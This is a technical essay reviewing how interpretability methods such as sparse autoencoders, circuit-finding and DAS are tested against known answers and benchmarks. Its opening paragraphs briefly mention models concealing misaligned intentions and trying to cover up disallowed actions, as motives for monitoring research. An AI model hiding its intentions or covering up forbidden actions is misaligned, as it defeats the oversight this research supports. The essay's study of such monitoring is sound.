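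Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has since changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now puts more effort into research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned intentions that they don't put into words. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

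Both teams still look for the causes of particular outputs. Lindsey says one reason for the change is to investigate incidents, including models' attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of the context drove its decision, and a partial explanation of one run may be enough for that.

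## Testing the methods where the answer is known

Researchers studying a large model don't know in advance which features cause an output. Even if a latent has a sensible description and removing it lowers the right answer's logit by half a point, the latent may only overlap with the real cause. To learn how often a method goes wrong, researchers test it where they made the features themselves, where the task determines what a correct edit should do, or where the network has learned nothing for the method to find.

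### Dictionaries trained on invented features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features, and added up about 20 at a time to make artificial activations. They then trained sparse autoencoders with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at once, so a perfect dictionary was possible. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

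When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

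Good reconstruction is possible without the right features partly because common features do most of the work. In the realistic version, the commonest 7% of features account for half of all activations. It also helps to have many latents to choose from. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about one third with it, so subtracting its contribution removes about a ninth of the vector's squared length. Twenty such steps leave

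$$\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{20} \approx 0.09$$

A thorough search could therefore explain about 90% of the variance with directions that have nothing to do with the features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a case of this in artificial data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where some features are correlated or imply others. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, reconstructed this data well by fitting the interference between features, without learning the features themselves.

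### Trained networks with a partial answer key

Board games let researchers test these methods on a trained network against facts that anyone can check. A transformer trained only on lists of chess moves has to keep track of the pieces to predict legal moves. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Karvonen and others tried to read the board from dictionary latents. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 out of 1 for rebuilding the board, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a transformer with random weights.

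A score can be misleading even when the answer is known. The latents scored 0.52 at layer 1, although probes found little information about the board there. Many pieces were on their starting squares, so a guess could be right without any knowledge of the game. When the researchers ignored those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

Researchers can also train a network to use a circuit they have specified. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this for the sentences about Mary and John. They measured how often a method ranked a connection that belonged to the circuit above one that didn't. Attribution patching succeeded 73% of the time, and a version with integrated gradients 81%. Exact patching of one connection at a time succeeded 28% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that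 they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that single patches may not predict the effect of removing many connections together. Too few examples should pull the score towards 50% rather than below it, so the cause is probably more systematic.

### Finding circuits in ordinary models

Most of MIB uses ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, so there is no known circuit to compare with. Mueller and colleagues instead measure how faithful a method's circuits are at many sizes. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model's connections, one of their scores is

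$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A perfect method scores 0, and random circuits score about 0.75. For GPT-2 on the sentences about Mary and John, attribution patching scored 0.03 and exact patching scored 0.02. Ranking whole components instead of connections scored 0.38, because keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections. Across all the tasks, attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average.

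Differences between scores near zero mean little to anyone who wants a short explanation. Circuits with fewer than 1% of the connections cover only 1% of the range of $k$, so a method could get a faithfulness of 0 for all of them and still score 0.01.

An open competition later changed the ranking. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of several methods often gave better circuits. One team improved its results by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign from sample to sample. But no method was best on every test. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, that team's method scored 0.45, which was worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

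### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang et al., 2024) tests whether a method can change one fact without changing related ones. A tester replaces part of the activation on "Paris" with the matching part from "Tokyo". If the edit isolates the country, the model will place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. Swapping the whole activation changes every fact and leaving it alone changes none, so both score about 0.5.

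In RAVEL's original experiments on Llama2-7B, distributed alignment search (DAS) did best of five families of methods when it was trained on several objectives at once. DAS learns which directions to swap. MIB includes part of RAVEL along with other tasks. Besides DAS, MIB tests methods that train a mask to select which coordinates, principal components or latents to swap. The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the predicted result in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

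| What they swapped | City's continent | City's country | Position of the right option | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 46 | 35 |
| Principal components | 62 | 48 | 53 | 37 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 64 | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| Coordinates of the activation | 68 | 53 | 66 | 47 |
| Directions from DAS | 75 | 58 | 77 | 54 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step | 84 | 70 | – | 53 |
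| DAS with a small neural network | 83 | 70 | 81 | – |

The last two rows come from the competition. Mueller and colleagues summarise the earlier results as showing that latents are no better than neurons, but their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, not the hidden units of an MLP block. This makes the result worse for the dictionaries, since no operation in the network singles those coordinates out. It also means that latents were not compared with MLP neurons.

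DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions to succeed at this kind of swap, while the dictionaries learned theirs from ordinary text. The extra accuracy of the nonlinear versions might come from the map they use, since Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can succeed even when the network hasn't learned the task. Arad and colleagues therefore ask for more controls.

No method did well on the carried digit, and in Gemma-2 2B the results were at chance. We know the correct sum but not how the model computes it, so a low score here could mean either that the method is bad or that the model has no variable for the carried digit.

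### Scoring the dictionaries themselves

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures. Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on five of the measures, although several other designs reconstructed activations better. Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated descriptions in every design, but worsened absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general feature.

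Only two of the eight measures edit chosen latents and check the language model's output. One is RAVEL, and the other tests whether suppressing latents removes the model's knowledge of biology but not of other subjects. Two more remove latents but measure the effect on a probe. For example, spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that picks up gender as well as profession, removes the latents for gender, and checks whether the probe gets better at recognising professions. A good score shows that the probe depends on the removed latents, but the model may depend on different ones.

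These two probe-based measures have since done poorly in tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit by Chanin, tested six of the benchmark's measures. Shi and colleagues report that rerunning targeted probe perturbation on the same dictionary can produce scores with a standard deviation of 23%. By the audit's standard for comparing two single runs, one dictionary would have to beat another by about 90% to count as better. On artificial data, the other measure, spurious correlation removal, ranked a dictionary with the true directions and exact strengths below 11 of 35 trained ones.

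The audit recommends against using either measure, which removes two of the five wins for Matryoshka autoencoders. These autoencoders still lead on a measure of disentanglement that passed the audit, and on absorption, which it didn't test.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could detect 500 concepts in text and make Gemma-2 models write about them. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. For detection, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

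| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
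| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but very poor for steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A classifier that used only word counts, not the model's internals, detected concepts almost as well as the best latents, which means much of the detection task needs no interpretability.

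The concepts came from automatic labels for the latents, and Wu and colleagues attribute some of the poor steering to bad labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by matching latents to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept matches that scored well on an estimate of the latent's effect on the output, then chose a steering strength for each. These latents steered nearly as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. Because the selection kept at most the best 50 matches in each run, the study shows that some latents steer well, but it doesn't show that a dictionary will have a good latent for a concept chosen in advance.

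Steering scores are also indirect evidence of what causes an output. Prompting has the highest steering scores on AxBench, but using a prompt to make a model write about baseball doesn't identify the feature that made it mention baseball without that prompt.

### When there is nothing learned to find

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, and had a language model describe the latents. They tested each description by asking a language model which tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions did about as well with random weights as with trained ones. The descriptions did no better than chance in a control where each token got a new random vector every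 time it appeared.

Latents from random networks may score well because a random network still carries information about which token it received, so a latent that fires on a particular word can have an accurate label. These latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks covered a wider range. A high average description score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found learned computation, but this doesn't show that a trained model's latents are meaningless. The chess study shows that a test of something the network had to learn can clearly separate trained networks from random ones.

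Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and restricted the dictionary instead. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated descriptions (ordinary dictionaries scored 0.90), 0.69 on probing with a single latent (ordinary, 0.72), and 0.73 on RAVEL (ordinary, 0.72).

The restriction still allows large changes. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In a stricter version, the directions were fixed at their random starting values. Those dictionaries scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary ones. Doing nothing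 scores 0.5, so the random directions lost more than half of the useful effect.

Random directions still did better than nothing, perhaps because the tester trains a mask to choose among tens of thousands of latents and some combination of them will work. This makes a good benchmark score weaker evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. The result of an intervention on a particular latent still stands, because the edit changed the output wherever the direction came from. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluations rather than sparse autoencoders in general.

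Some tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from those with frozen random directions. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Makelov and others in which a few edits to latents had to reproduce the effect of changing the names in the sentences about Mary and John. The dictionaries with frozen directions did much worse than the trained ones. Limiting the number of edits makes it less likely that some combination will work by chance.

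### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, released by OpenAI in November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues changed the network to make it easier to check. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

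The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. Fixing the circuit at its average activation instead, and leaving the rest of the network intact, severely damaged performance. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

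The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the matching mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with too many. Both predictions were right for the full model. These correct predictions are stronger evidence than the ablations alone,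 because they were about inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some parts of these circuits also responded to other things in ordinary code. The main drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability. The researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect such models to match frontier models.

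They also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model to match the ordinary model, together with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. As with other steering, this doesn't show that the ordinary model normally determines the type of mark this way.

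### Choosing units, and trusting the results elsewhere

Supervised directions have the best record when a researcher can name the variable and build pairs of inputs that differ in it. They are less useful when nobody knows what to look for, the case dictionaries are meant for. In that case, the evidence favours using latents to suggest candidates and judging each by its effect on the output rather than by its label, as Jørgensen and Hansen partly did.

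MLP neurons have been tested less. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries did better than neurons on probing and automated descriptions, but neither test measures causes. Arora and colleagues made the best direct comparison so far, and found that circuits of neurons could be as small as circuits of latents. MIB's fixed tasks would be a good place to repeat that comparison.

Failures on artificial data are easier to generalise than successes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a method is unlikely to work on real models if it fails on data where features are linear by design. This argument holds only if the artificial data is also easier in other ways. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the other active features shift a reading by about 0.44 times the strength of a typical feature. If about 200 features are active at once in Gemma-2-2B, as one estimate suggested, and their directions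 are roughly random, the shift there would be about 0.29. The artificial task may be harder in this respect, and its recovery rate of 7% to 9% isn't an estimate for Gemma. The result does show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features.

Results also change with model size. Matryoshka autoencoders lost their advantage at removing spurious correlations in Pythia-160M, and Heap and colleagues found that description scores separated trained from random networks better in small models than in large ones. The models in these four benchmarks have at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the tasks have a short answer that the researchers knew beforehand.
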